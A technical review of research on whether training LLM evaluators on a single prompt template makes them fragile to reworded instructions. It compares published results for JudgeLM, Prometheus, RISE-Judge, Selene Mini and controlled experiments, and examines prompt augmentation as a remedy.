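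2. A small increase in $a$ lowers the loss exactly as much as the same increase in $b$, so gradient descent raises both equally.
3. If both start at 0 and training stops when the sum reaches 4, each ends at 2. The probability of a correct verdict is then $\sigma(4) = 98\%$ under the training template and $\sigma(2) = 88\%$ under an unfamiliar one.

Suppose the model was already a good judge before training, with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. Training to the same total gives $a = 3.5$ and $b = 0.5$, and the probabilities are 98% and 97%. The drop shrinks from 10 points to 1 because the model had less to learn.

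Accuracy under the unfamiliar wording rises in both cases, from 50% to 88% and from 95% to 97%. A drop between seen and unseen wordings therefore does not prove that training harmed the model. Showing harm requires comparing the trained and untrained models under the same unseen wordings. Training would cause harm only if it damaged something the model could already do, such as following instructions, and this toy model does not include that kind of damage.

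### Why ordinary training might reduce sensitivity

A model that has not been trained as an evaluator must infer what "relevant" or "coherent" means from the instruction alone, so a small change in phrasing can change whether it answers yes or no. After training on thousands of labelled examples of how to apply these terms, it may depend less on the exact wording.

Training can also make verdicts more decisive. If rewording lowers the log-odds of a yes by 1, it reverses a verdict whose log-odds were 0.5 but not one whose log-odds were 4. An evaluator with fewer borderline verdicts will therefore reverse fewer verdicts, even if rewording shifts its log-odds as much as it did before training.

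These arguments don't rule out the toy model's drop, because training could make an evaluator steadier across ten unfamiliar wordings and still leave it most accurate under the wording it was trained on.

### Four early judges outside their own format

The most direct evidence on general evaluators comes from an old study of four judges built on the first two generations of Meta's LLaMA models. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairwise comparisons, Prometheus on pointwise scores, and Auto-J on both. Huang and colleagues ran each judge on the others' test sets, changing its original prompt as little as possible.

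The first three result columns below give agreement with the correct pairwise verdicts. The last gives the correlation with reference scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing between answers | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
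| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Most comparisons in the table change the questions and responses as well as the mode, but Prometheus was tested on the same answers in two modes. It did very badly when it had to choose between two answers in one prompt. Its results improved by 16 to 32 points when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. The model could evidently distinguish many of the answers, but not when the mode was unfamiliar.

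This is strong evidence of dependence on the training format. But changing the mode also changes the task, so we can't infer much about how Prometheus would handle a rephrased version of its usual scoring instruction.

#### Judges that ignored the new instruction

Huang and colleagues also adapted the prompts to particular criteria, such as factual accuracy and toxicity. Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well with their original, general prompts as with the adapted ones. On factual accuracy in question answering, for example, Auto-J scored 58.3% with the adapted prompt and 59.6% with the original. The researchers conclude that both models had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

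In the same table, however, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy at picking the safer of two responses from 71.8% to 86.9%, so its judgments still depended on the instructions to some extent. This was the only one of the five datasets that required a choice between responses. On the others, the judges gave scores, and the researchers searched for the cut-off that best turned those scores into labels. If the adapted prompt had shifted every score by the same amount, a new cut-off would have hidden the change.

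When asked to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format and did not reason first. This was the clearest sign of a fixed habit. Their accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but a user who needed the reasoning would still call its absence a failure.

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's score on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's score stayed at 69.0%. GPT-4 also lost 11 points on this test, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause of such drops.

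#### Is the fixed template to blame?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one task with a fixed template turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". To support this, they trained new models on the four judges' data. On the JudgeLM test, a version of the language model Vicuna that wrote its verdicts scored 82.4%, a version with a simple classification layer scored 82.2%, and DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size, scored 81.3%. On the Prometheus test, the three models' scores correlated at 0.95 or more with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

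The experiment shows that a model can do well on these tests without the general abilities of a large language model. This would be expected if the instruction never changes and so carries no information about the verdict. But the researchers trained no comparison model on varied templates, so the narrow range of tasks, the teacher's labels or the fixed template could each explain the judges' limitations.

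*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) had already reported a related problem, which it calls "format bias". Judges trained without reference answers did poorly when a prompt included one, and judges trained with references did poorly without them. However, a reference adds information, and GPT-4, which supplied the training verdicts, also changed its scores for most examples when given one. The correct verdict may therefore differ between the two formats, so this is another change of task.

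### Later tests of trained evaluators

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested newer specialised models on custom criteria, using 534 labelled examples from eight datasets. On average, each did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size with a basic prompt. Prometheus 2, which was designed for custom criteria, beat Qwen on only one dataset. The study suggests this was probably because the test required yes-or-no verdicts, which Prometheus 2 had not been trained to give, and left out the reference answers that the model relies on.

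The other specialised models were safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and were not meant to follow new instructions. Granite Guardian, also a safety model, beat Qwen on four of the six datasets within its intended use. These results are a reason not to give specialised models arbitrary new criteria. They don't isolate the effect of single-format training, because the study compares different models instead of the same model before and after training.

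*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that scores from JudgeLM, a trained judge, stayed relatively stable between a minimal prompt and one with a detailed rubric. Scores from a prompted GPT-based judge changed more. For one set of answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its average fell from 7.04 with the minimal prompt to 6.60 with the rubric. But a rubric can add criteria, which may be a good reason for scores to change. JudgeLM may have been stable because it assesses quality reliably or because it pays little attention to the rubric, and average scores aren't enough to determine which.

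### A controlled test on relevance judgements

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the same models before and after training on one instruction. The models performed a search task, labeling passages "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a query. This task is narrower than judging chatbot answers but closely resembles JudgeSense's relevance task, and the study is the closest here to a controlled experiment on evaluators.

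Choi trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Each training run used a single instruction, and Choi repeated every run with three random seeds. For the test, GPT-5.5 wrote candidate paraphrases, which Choi checked and revised by hand to produce ten instructions, none identical to a training instruction.

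For each passage, Choi calculated

$$s = \log P(\text{Relevant}) - \log P(\text{Irrelevant})$$

and ranked the passages by $s$. The quality measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for placing the most relevant passages near the top of the first ten. "Sensitivity" below is the standard deviation of that measure across the ten instructions. The short training instruction simply asks whether the passage answers the query, while the long one defines relevance in detail.

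| Model | Measure | Before training | Trained on short instruction | Trained on long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Average quality | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | Average quality | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | Average quality | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

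Training on a single instruction cut the two smaller models' sensitivity to rewording by 54% to 71%. Both models also ranked passages better under all ten unfamiliar wordings. Single-format training therefore does not always make models less robust.

At 8B, sensitivity fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the long one. Neither change was statistically clear on its own, but the difference between them was (0.010, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.017). The difference had the same direction in all three runs, and a third, fairly detailed instruction gave almost the same contrast with the short one. Among other model families, Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference that could have been chance, and Mistral 7B showed none.

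Training on the long instruction also produced the only two cases in which average quality fell for a particular wording. The larger fall, from 0.702 to 0.690, came with the brief question "Does the passage answer the query?" and is smaller than the variation between training runs. The long instruction was also more explicit about what to exclude, so it is unclear whether its length or its explicitness made it different.

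#### The advantage of a familiar wording

The ranking experiment can't measure the drop as defined earlier, because Choi did not test the models on their training instructions. A second experiment, on whether products match shopping searches, did include them. Choi trained Qwen3 8B on either of two instructions, E1 and E10, and tested it on both and on eight others. Averaging the published accuracies gives:

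| Wording at test | Before training | Trained on E1 | Trained on E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| E10 | 66.5% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Average of the other eight | 65.6% | 66.7% | 66.5% |

The model trained on E1 was 3.6 points more accurate under E1 than under the eight wordings that neither model trained on. The corresponding gap for the model trained on E10 was 3.1 points. Both models were about one point more accurate than the untrained model on those eight wordings. In this experiment, the gaps come from a large gain on the familiar wording and a small gain on the others.

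Some of that gap reflects differences between the instructions themselves. The table allows a fairer comparison under E1 and E10, because only one of the two models had trained on each. The model that had trained on the instruction was 1.5 points more accurate under E1 and 1.3 points more accurate under E10. These differences are too small for three training runs to establish their exact size.

The change in sensitivity after training also depended on how Choi read the verdicts. When the model wrote its answer, sensitivity rose from 0.012 to 0.014 with E1 and 0.017 with E10. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 with E1 and stayed at 0.014 with E10. Both calculations include the training instruction among the ten wordings, so the model's unusually high accuracy on that instruction adds to the spread after training.

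### Evidence from other tasks

Research on general language tasks more often finds a harmful effect. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested models trained on large collections of instructions. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for existing benchmarks, then compared the models' accuracy with these instructions to their accuracy with instructions from the training collections.

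Every model did worse overall with the new instructions. The drop ranged from 2.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to 5.6 for Alpaca 7B, and averaged 3.8 across the five models in the main results. It also varied widely by task. Alpaca 7B lost 15.7 points on classification into several categories, while T0++ gained 0.2 on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The drop did not seem to shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

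Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5 11B familiar instructions for the wrong task, chosen so that the output format still fitted. On average, these worked better than correct but unfamiliar instructions. This fits the idea that a model can learn to respond to a familiar phrase as a cue, regardless of its meaning. The unfamiliar instructions may also have been harder to follow, since different people wrote them. The researchers did not test this by running the untrained versions of the models on both sets.

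These models had trained on many instructions, so the study can't isolate the effect of training on only one. It shows that a drop can remain even after varied training.

Two studies come closer to single-format training. In *PhysioBench* (2026), models answered questions about physiological signals, such as heart and brain recordings, and those trained with one question template generally did worse on equivalent wordings they had not seen. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) fine-tuned models on Japanese language tasks with one template. The training partly carried over to other templates, but performance often varied because the new template required a different answer format.

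By contrast, all 12 models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, the study of random sampling described earlier, varied less across the altered prompts after training. However, the alterations were mild.

An evaluator's accuracy probably drops more the further a new wording is from the one it was trained on. Sun and colleagues measured this distance using the models' internal representations. They found that new instructions for multiple-choice knowledge questions were closer to the training instructions than those for other tasks, and that accuracy dropped less on these questions. An evaluator might therefore stay accurate when a user swaps in a synonym but fail when the user restructures the whole prompt.

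### Unreadable replies and wrong verdicts

Some of a trained evaluator's drop may come from replies that the software can't read. If those count as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of readable replies} \times \text{accuracy on readable replies}$$

Suppose an evaluator is 80% accurate under its training template, and the scoring software can read every reply. Under a new template, its accuracy falls to 60%. The evaluator may be making more mistakes, with every reply still readable. Or its judgement may still be 80% accurate, but a quarter of its replies are unreadable and count as wrong ($0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$). Better software could fix the unreadable replies but not the mistakes in judgement.

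Some of the worst published results for trained evaluators may involve both. Prometheus's 24.6% on the JudgeLM test is lower than random guessing among the three outcomes (A, B or a tie) would give. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a developer's report on another evaluator, lists an accuracy of 38.6% for Prometheus 2 on LLM-AggreFact, a yes/no test of whether documents support claims. Random guessing would give 50%. The report counts parsing failures as incorrect, so an unfamiliar output format could explain part of the low score.

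General-purpose models can have the same problem. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* measured formatting separately from correctness. Most of the 12 models in its final tests followed the required format about 99% of the time, but models of up to 32B parameters did so only 74% to 85% of the time with a step-by-step prompt on one complex dataset. Some models also returned "somewhat_similar" when the only permitted labels were "similar" and "not_similar". Software can read that answer but cannot count it as either verdict.

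Formatting errors can't explain the drop in Choi's shopping experiment, because 99.8% of replies had a valid label. Comparing label probabilities removes unreadable replies, and the gap between the training wording and the eight others was still 2.6 points for E1 and 2.9 for E10.

Accuracy measured only on parseable replies can overstate how well a model judges, because the model may break the required format more often on hard items, which are then left out. Researchers can check for this by reading the failed replies by hand or by comparing label probabilities for every item.

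### When the item changes instead of the instruction

A trained evaluator can also fail because the questions or kinds of answers differ from those in its training data. When a user changes both the prompt and the questions or answers being evaluated, running the original prompt template on the new material shows how much of the drop in performance comes from each change.

Singh and colleagues show that evaluators can lose substantial accuracy on new items. They trained three models to judge pairs of answers, mostly to olympiad-level mathematics problems. With all three training methods they used, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 points. Varying the template would not address this problem, because the change was in the answers rather than the instruction.

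An evaluator can also learn a misleading cue from the material it evaluates. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied judges that identify the step at which an AI agent made a mistake. The benchmark's creators had inserted an error into each of 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the step with the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

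Qwen judges fine-tuned on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then left the error in place and added plausible reasoning after it. The fine-tuned 1.5B judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the 8B judges lost 31 and 36. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model lost only 4.5 points from the same change, and neither general-purpose judge lost more than 9. Unreadable replies counted as misses, but they made up at most 5% of any model's answers, too few to explain the large losses.

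The mechanism resembles template overfitting, since the training data did not separate the task from a convenient surface feature, but the remedy is different. Rewording the instruction a hundred ways would leave the cue in almost every training example, so a judge could still rely on it.

The early judges that Huang and colleagues tested also tended to favor polished answers. On sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer looked better, they picked the right one only 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

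### How far the claim is established for evaluators

The evidence is strongest for changes in evaluation mode and output format. Prometheus could score answers but not choose between them, and JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their trained output format when prompted for another. These are early models, but Prometheus 2's difficulties suggest that the problem persisted.

The case is much weaker for rewording alone. Choi's shopping experiment found a drop of about 3 points, and the benefit from familiarity was 1 to 1.5 points when the two training instructions were compared fairly. Training on one wording also improved average accuracy on the others. It is therefore reasonable to expect a trained evaluator to do best under its own template, but not to assume that training made it worse than the original model under every other template.

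Choi's models had at most 9 billion parameters and chose between two labels. General-purpose models are most sensitive to wording when they rate texts on longer scales, so an evaluator trained to give such ratings could have a larger drop. Huang and colleagues studied broad judges that do give ratings, but never reworded an instruction while keeping the criterion, mode and output form fixed.

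## Prompt augmentation and whether it reduces the drop

Prompt augmentation means fine-tuning an evaluator on examples in many templates instead of one, with the correct verdicts unchanged. In controlled experiments on other language tasks, it usually improved results under new wordings. The gain was large when the model had trained on the task and smaller when the task was new. Several developers of evaluators train on varied prompts, and their models score about the same under different test prompts. But the three evaluators described below have no matching version trained on a single template, so their results can't show that the varied prompts made them stable.

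### The training procedure

The developer starts with labelled items, such as pairs of answers with the better one marked, and then follows these steps:

1. Write a set of templates, or have a language model generate them.
2. Check that each template asks for the same judgement as the original, and correct or discard any that don't.
3. Set some templates aside for testing.
4. For each training item, draw one of the remaining templates at random and insert the item.
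5. Keep the item's correct verdict, but write it in the form that the template requires.
6. Train on the result, drawing a new template each time the item comes up again.

The correct verdict for the ice question is A under every template, though one template may require "Verdict: A" and another may require a JSON object containing the letter. A template that asked for the worse answer would make B the correct label, so step 2 should catch it.

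If the training target includes a critique, the developer may have to rewrite that too. For example, if a template never mentions creativity, a critique that discusses it would teach the evaluator to write about criteria that aren't in the instruction.

Let $t(x)$ be the prompt made by inserting item $x$ into template $t$, and let $y_t$ be the correct evaluation in the form that $t$ requires. Single-format training with template $t_0$ minimises

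$$L_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log M(y_{t_0} \mid t_0(x))\right]$$

Prompt augmentation draws templates from a distribution $q$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{many}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim q}\left[-\log M(y_t \mid t(x))\right]$$

The second loss averages over templates as well as items. Drawing one template per item gives an unbiased estimate of that average, so adding templates doesn't require more training examples. With 10,000 items and 100 templates, each template appears about 100 times per pass through the data.

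A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the evaluator gives the same verdict under every wording. It could still fail on a template that $q$ seldom draws. The loss also doesn't compare the evaluator's outputs across templates, but a consistency penalty would add that comparison.

### How many templates, and what should differ between them

The toy model from the previous section divided the log-odds of a correct verdict into a general part, $a$, and a part that depends on the training template, $b$. It can also show what happens with $K$ training templates. Suppose the templates have nothing in common, so each has its own $b_k$:

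1. Every training example raises $a$, but an example under template $k$ raises only that template's $b_k$.
2. Each $b_k$ therefore grows $1/K$ times as fast as $a$.
3. If the sum $a + b_k$ reaches $s$, the general part is $a = sK/(K+1)$, and accuracy under a completely unfamiliar template is $\sigma(a)$.

The sum $s$ also grows more slowly with more templates. After an amount of training $\tau$, it satisfies $s + e^s - 1 = (1 + 1/K)\tau$. Every model in the table has the same amount of training, which is enough to bring the single-format model to $s = 4$.

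| Training templates | Accuracy, seen wordings | Accuracy, unseen wordings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 points |
| 2 | 97.6% | 92.2% | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 97.0% | 94.7% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 96.7% | 95.6% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 0.1 points |

These are not predictions for real evaluators, but they suggest checking whether the first few templates bring most of the benefit and whether the added templates slightly lower accuracy under familiar wordings.

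Real templates always have something in common, and an evaluator trained on them can still come to depend on what they share, such as an ending that asks for "Verdict:" and a letter. A hundred rewordings of one sentence may therefore help less than ten templates that also differ in the role, the order of the parts, the layout and the output format. The correct answer to each example must stay the same across templates.

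### RISE-Judge

RISE-Judge, an evaluator that picks the better of two answers, shows what augmentation looks like in practice. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained it from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They began with a standard template that lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and requires the winning letter in double square brackets. GPT-4o then rewrote the template according to instructions that a program drew at random:

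| Part of the template | What GPT-4o did with it |
|---|---|
| Role | Always rewrote it to suit the criteria |
| Criteria | Kept them (75%), described them in more detail (15%), made them more complex and added examples (5%), or replaced them with new ones (5%) |
| Presentation of the criteria | Kept it (70%), used clearer Markdown formatting (25%), or used description only (5%) |
| Output form | Kept it (85%), changed it to JSON (10%), or chose another form that software can read easily (5%) |
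| Language | Simplified Chinese (60%) or English (40%) |

If the program made these draws independently, about 45% of the templates ($0.75 \times 0.70 \times 0.85$) kept the original criteria, presentation and output form, and differed only in role, language and phrasing.

GPT-4o then judged each pair of answers under a rewritten template, once in each order. When it picked the answer marked as better both times, its judgement could go into the supervised fine-tuning data. The pairs it got wrong were used for DPO. After its first stage of training, RISE-Judge judged each of these pairs six times to supply the correct and incorrect judgements.

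The final model, trained on 20,000 examples at each stage, scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size.

#### The test with three prompts

Yu and colleagues tested whether the varied templates had made the model adaptable by running RewardBench with three prompts: the benchmark's standard English prompt, a short Chinese prompt with no criteria, and a longer Chinese prompt with detailed criteria. Accuracy varied little between them, which the researchers attribute to their rewriting of the templates.

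The experiment can't establish that training on varied prompts made RISE-Judge steadier, because none of the paper's ablations trains a matched model on one template. Such a model might have been just as steady. The ablations, which retrain the model with one factor changed, cover the training stages, the amount of data and the model size.

The test prompts were also fairly similar to the training prompts. The standard English prompt is almost identical to the template that GPT-4o was rewriting, apart from an added request for step-by-step analysis. The researchers say the longer Chinese prompt resembles the training instructions. The short Chinese prompt is the closest to an unseen format, but it still requires the verdict in the usual double brackets. Many individual verdicts could also have changed even if overall accuracy stayed similar.

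### Two other evaluators trained on varied prompts

Wang and colleagues got their variety mainly by using many datasets. Their 680,000 training examples come from more than 20 sources. They wrote an evaluation rubric for each source by hand, keeping the original instructions to human annotators where these existed. The judges see many instructions in training, but the wording changes along with the task, which differs from showing one item under several equivalent wordings. The verdict-only examples mentioned earlier also varied the form of the output.

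They tested the judges on seven pairwise benchmarks with three kinds of prompt, and ran the original instruction-tuned models on the same prompts. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One general prompt | A tailored prompt for each benchmark | A prompt asking for pros and cons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before judge training | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 8B, after | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 12B, before | 71.4% | 71.8% | 27.5% |
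| 12B, after | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| 70B, before | 81.1% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| 70B, after | 83.9% | 84.3% | 83.8% |

The trained judges' accuracy varied by no more than half a point across the three prompts. But the 8B model's accuracy varied by only 0.4 points before training, so its consistency after training is not evidence that training made it robust.

The 12B model gives stronger evidence that training helps. Before training, its accuracy fell to 27.5% on the prompt asking for pros and cons, because it had trouble producing the required output format. The trained version did not have this problem. This is a real gain in robustness, but it concerns the format of the reply rather than the quality of the judgement.

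A fourth prompt, RewardBench's default, had a large effect on the original models. The 8B model averaged 53.2% with it, 18 points below its score with the researchers' general prompt. The comparison of prompts for the trained judges leaves out this default, which would have been a much harder test.

None of the three prompts is a strict rewording of another, either. The general prompt and the one asking for pros and cons contain the same rules word for word but ask for different reasoning. The tailored prompts change the criteria.

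Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter evaluator, was also trained on varied templates, using 577,000 examples from 16 datasets. *Atla Selene Mini* tests it on RewardBench with the original prompt, Markdown and JSON versions, a version asking for pros and cons, and one with simplified instructions. Selene Mini's score varied little across these formats and was always higher than that of Llama 3.1 8B without this training.

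The Markdown and JSON versions repeat the same rules almost word for word, so they test changes in layout. Only the simplified version rephrases the rules. The results are good evidence that Selene Mini's improvement over the original model wasn't confined to one prompt layout. But the original model had no judge training at all, so the comparison can't show how much the varied training templates contributed.

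Training Selene Mini took 16 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is short enough that the developer could have trained a control with one template per type of task and compared the two evaluators on the same prompts.

### Controlled comparisons on other tasks

#### New prompts for a familiar task

The clearest evidence that training on varied prompts helps comes from multiple-choice reasoning and reading comprehension tasks. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately for each task. Ten language models generated the prompts, some with human-written examples and some without. The researchers randomly held out one prompt in nine for testing.

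During training, the program draws a prompt, uses it for a fixed number of steps and then draws another. Each example appears once per pass, however many prompts there are.

For comparison, they trained models on a single prompt, chosen in one of four ways. The table includes only a human-written prompt and one chosen by an automatic search, which gave the best average result of the four. Each entry is the mean accuracy on the held-out prompts, with the standard deviation across those prompts in parentheses.

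| Task | No fine-tuning | One human-written prompt | One prompt chosen by search | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.4% (9.8) | 92.4% (2.8) | 92.5% (2.4) | 93.8% (0.7) |
| PIQA | 74.7% (6.2) | 77.9% (2.4) | 83.5% (2.2) | 89.3% (0.6) |
| WinoGrande | 45.2% (11.8) | 78.2% (8.0) | 74.8% (3.8) | 82.1% (0.8) |
| RACE, middle school | 71.4% (7.3) | 79.9% (6.3) | 83.5% (5.1) | 87.3% (2.2) |
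| RACE, high school | 67.6% (6.8) | 81.1% (4.5) | 82.4% (4.5) | 85.2% (1.7) |

Training on many prompts gave the highest accuracy and the smallest spread on every task. Its average accuracy across the five tasks was 4.2 points higher than that of training on the prompt chosen by search, and 5.7 points higher than that of training on the human-written prompt.

Single-prompt training with the human-written prompt also raised average accuracy on unfamiliar prompts from 61% to 82% and reduced the average standard deviation from 8.4 to 4.8 points. Choi found the same pattern in the smaller models trained to judge relevance. Since training on one wording improved performance on others in both studies, the case for augmentation is that it improves performance more than single-prompt training does.

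The choice of the single training prompt also mattered. On WinoGrande, mean accuracy on the held-out prompts ranged from 66.8% to 78.2% depending on the training prompt.

The table covers only held-out prompts, so it shows better accuracy under new wordings but not how much accuracy drops from familiar wordings to new ones. The held-out prompts also came from the same ten language models as the training prompts. Prompts written by users might differ more from the training prompts, so the benefit could be smaller for them.

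#### New tasks as well as new prompts

Sadrieh and Štefánik ran a harder test. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task absent from training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The single-template models saw one template per dataset, while the others saw every example under all 4 to 12 of its dataset's templates.

This full pairing produced several times as many training prompts. The control described earlier, a single-template model trained for the same number of steps, covers only the two small models. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely the model's reply matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

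| Model | Measure | One template | One template, trained longer | Many templates, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Average | 51.4 | 51.9 | 55.4 |
| | Worst template | 30.8 | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Average | 47.9 | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| | Worst template | 21.0 | 24.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Average | 63.4 | – | 66.8 |
| | Worst template | 41.6 | – | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average | 63.9 | – | 64.2 |
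| | Worst template | 51.9 | – | 45.8 |

Three of the four models improved clearly. For the small models, longer training on one template produced nearly half of Qwen's improvement on the worst template and about a third of Llama's. The rest of the gain is better evidence that varied templates help. The 8B models have no control trained longer on one template, so some of Qwen3 8B's gain may come from extra training.

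Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved on average, and its score on the worst template fell by 6 points. The researchers suggest that it had less room to improve, since its single-template version was already much steadier than the others.

Even with varied training, the models remained very sensitive to the choice of template. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was 56% of the average score with single-template training. The most reliable alternative, which puts only one template in each batch, reduced the gap to 42%.

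That schedule is modelled on the one Wei and colleagues used. To see why mixing templates within a batch might be worse, Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated the change that each template would make to the model on its own. For 57% to 64% of the trainable parameters, at least two templates would have caused changes in opposite directions. The conflict was strongest in the model's early layers, which suggests that much of it came from surface wording. Ordinary shuffling worked nearly as well in most cases, so developers need not worry much about the schedule.

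#### Better answers or better formatting?

Sadrieh and Štefánik also removed formatting from the problem by giving the models the possible answers and checking whether they ranked the correct one first, instead of having them write a reply. Most of the benefit then disappeared. Training on shuffled templates changed accuracy under the worst template by between −1.1 and +0.3 points, and on Qwen3 8B all the training methods had average accuracies within 0.3 points of one another.

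The researchers prefer to measure written replies, because a model's behaviour can change considerably while the correct option still scores slightly higher than the others. This is reasonable, since users read what the model writes. But the contrast between the two measures suggests that varied training mostly taught these models to reply in the expected form under unfamiliar prompts, and did less to improve their ability to find the right answer.

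The same may be true of evaluators. If so, training on varied prompts would fix many replies that software can't read or that use the wrong labels, as it may have done for Wang and colleagues' 12B judge, but it would correct fewer mistaken judgements.

#### Why the two studies differ

The likeliest reason for the larger gains in Wei and colleagues' study is that their models were tested on the tasks they had trained on. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much a model's predicted next words differed between templates, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical:

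| Model | Training tasks: one template | Training tasks: many | New tasks: one template | New tasks: many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.068 |

Training on varied templates reduced the differences by 60% to 78% on new examples of the training tasks. On new tasks, the differences shrank by about a fifth in the 8B models and did not shrink in the small models. The models had learned that particular wordings of particular tasks were equivalent, but they had learned much less about rewording in general.

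Augmentation should help considerably when a user rephrases a criterion from the evaluator's training data, because this resembles Wei and colleagues' experiment. If the user writes a new criterion, the situation is closer to Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment, and the benefit may be small. A developer who wants evaluators to handle new criteria should therefore vary the criteria in training as well as their wording.

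In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues compared four methods for improving robustness on eight models and 52 language tasks. They also tested the methods under several kinds of distribution shift, where test conditions differ from those in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik point out that the study concentrates on small changes such as different separators. It is therefore more relevant to layout than to whether a model can cope with a reworded instruction.

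### The cost under the original prompt

A developer whose users never change the prompt gains nothing from augmentation and could lose accuracy. In the toy model, the loss is 1.5 points with ten templates, but the experiments above don't measure it directly. Wei and colleagues' comparison covers held-out prompts, and none of Sadrieh and Štefánik's test tasks was in the training data.

The score under the best test template is the nearest substitute for the score under the training prompt. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on shuffled templates, the best-template score rose by 1.4 and 1.7 points for the two Qwen models and fell by 0.6 and 0.9 points for the two Llama models. These results show no sign of a large loss, but the best template in a test is not the same as the prompt a model was trained on.

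In Choi's shopping experiment, familiarity with a wording added 1.3 to 1.5 points, so an evaluator would lose about that much if augmentation removed the whole advantage and had no other effect. Including the original template in the training set and sampling it more often than the others should reduce the loss. The two-by-two test described earlier would measure the loss.

### Teaching the evaluator to ignore the criterion

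Augmentation teaches an evaluator that many differences between prompts don't affect the verdict. If some templates change the criterion but keep the same verdict, the evaluator learns that the criterion doesn't matter either. Suppose a developer adds a version of the ice prompt that says "Prefer the shorter answer" but keeps A as the correct verdict. Answer B is shorter, so training on this example rewards the evaluator for ignoring its instructions.

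RISE-Judge's training data could contain examples of this kind. In 5% of the rewrites, GPT-4o replaced the criteria with new ones, but the verdict treated as correct still came from the original dataset. If GPT-4o followed the new criteria and chose the other answer, the pipeline counted its judgement as a mistake. The pair could then go to the DPO stage, which would train the model to prefer the dataset's verdict over the one that followed from the new criteria.

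This may rarely happen, because most sensible criteria favour the same answer. In one published training example, the rewritten prompt lists clarity, informativeness, logic, relevance and coherence, but not accuracy. The task is to make the word "ravioli" bold in a sentence, and one answer also makes "salad" bold. The answer that changes only "ravioli" is better under the old criteria and probably under the new ones too. The risk is greater when criteria conflict, as brevity and detail do.

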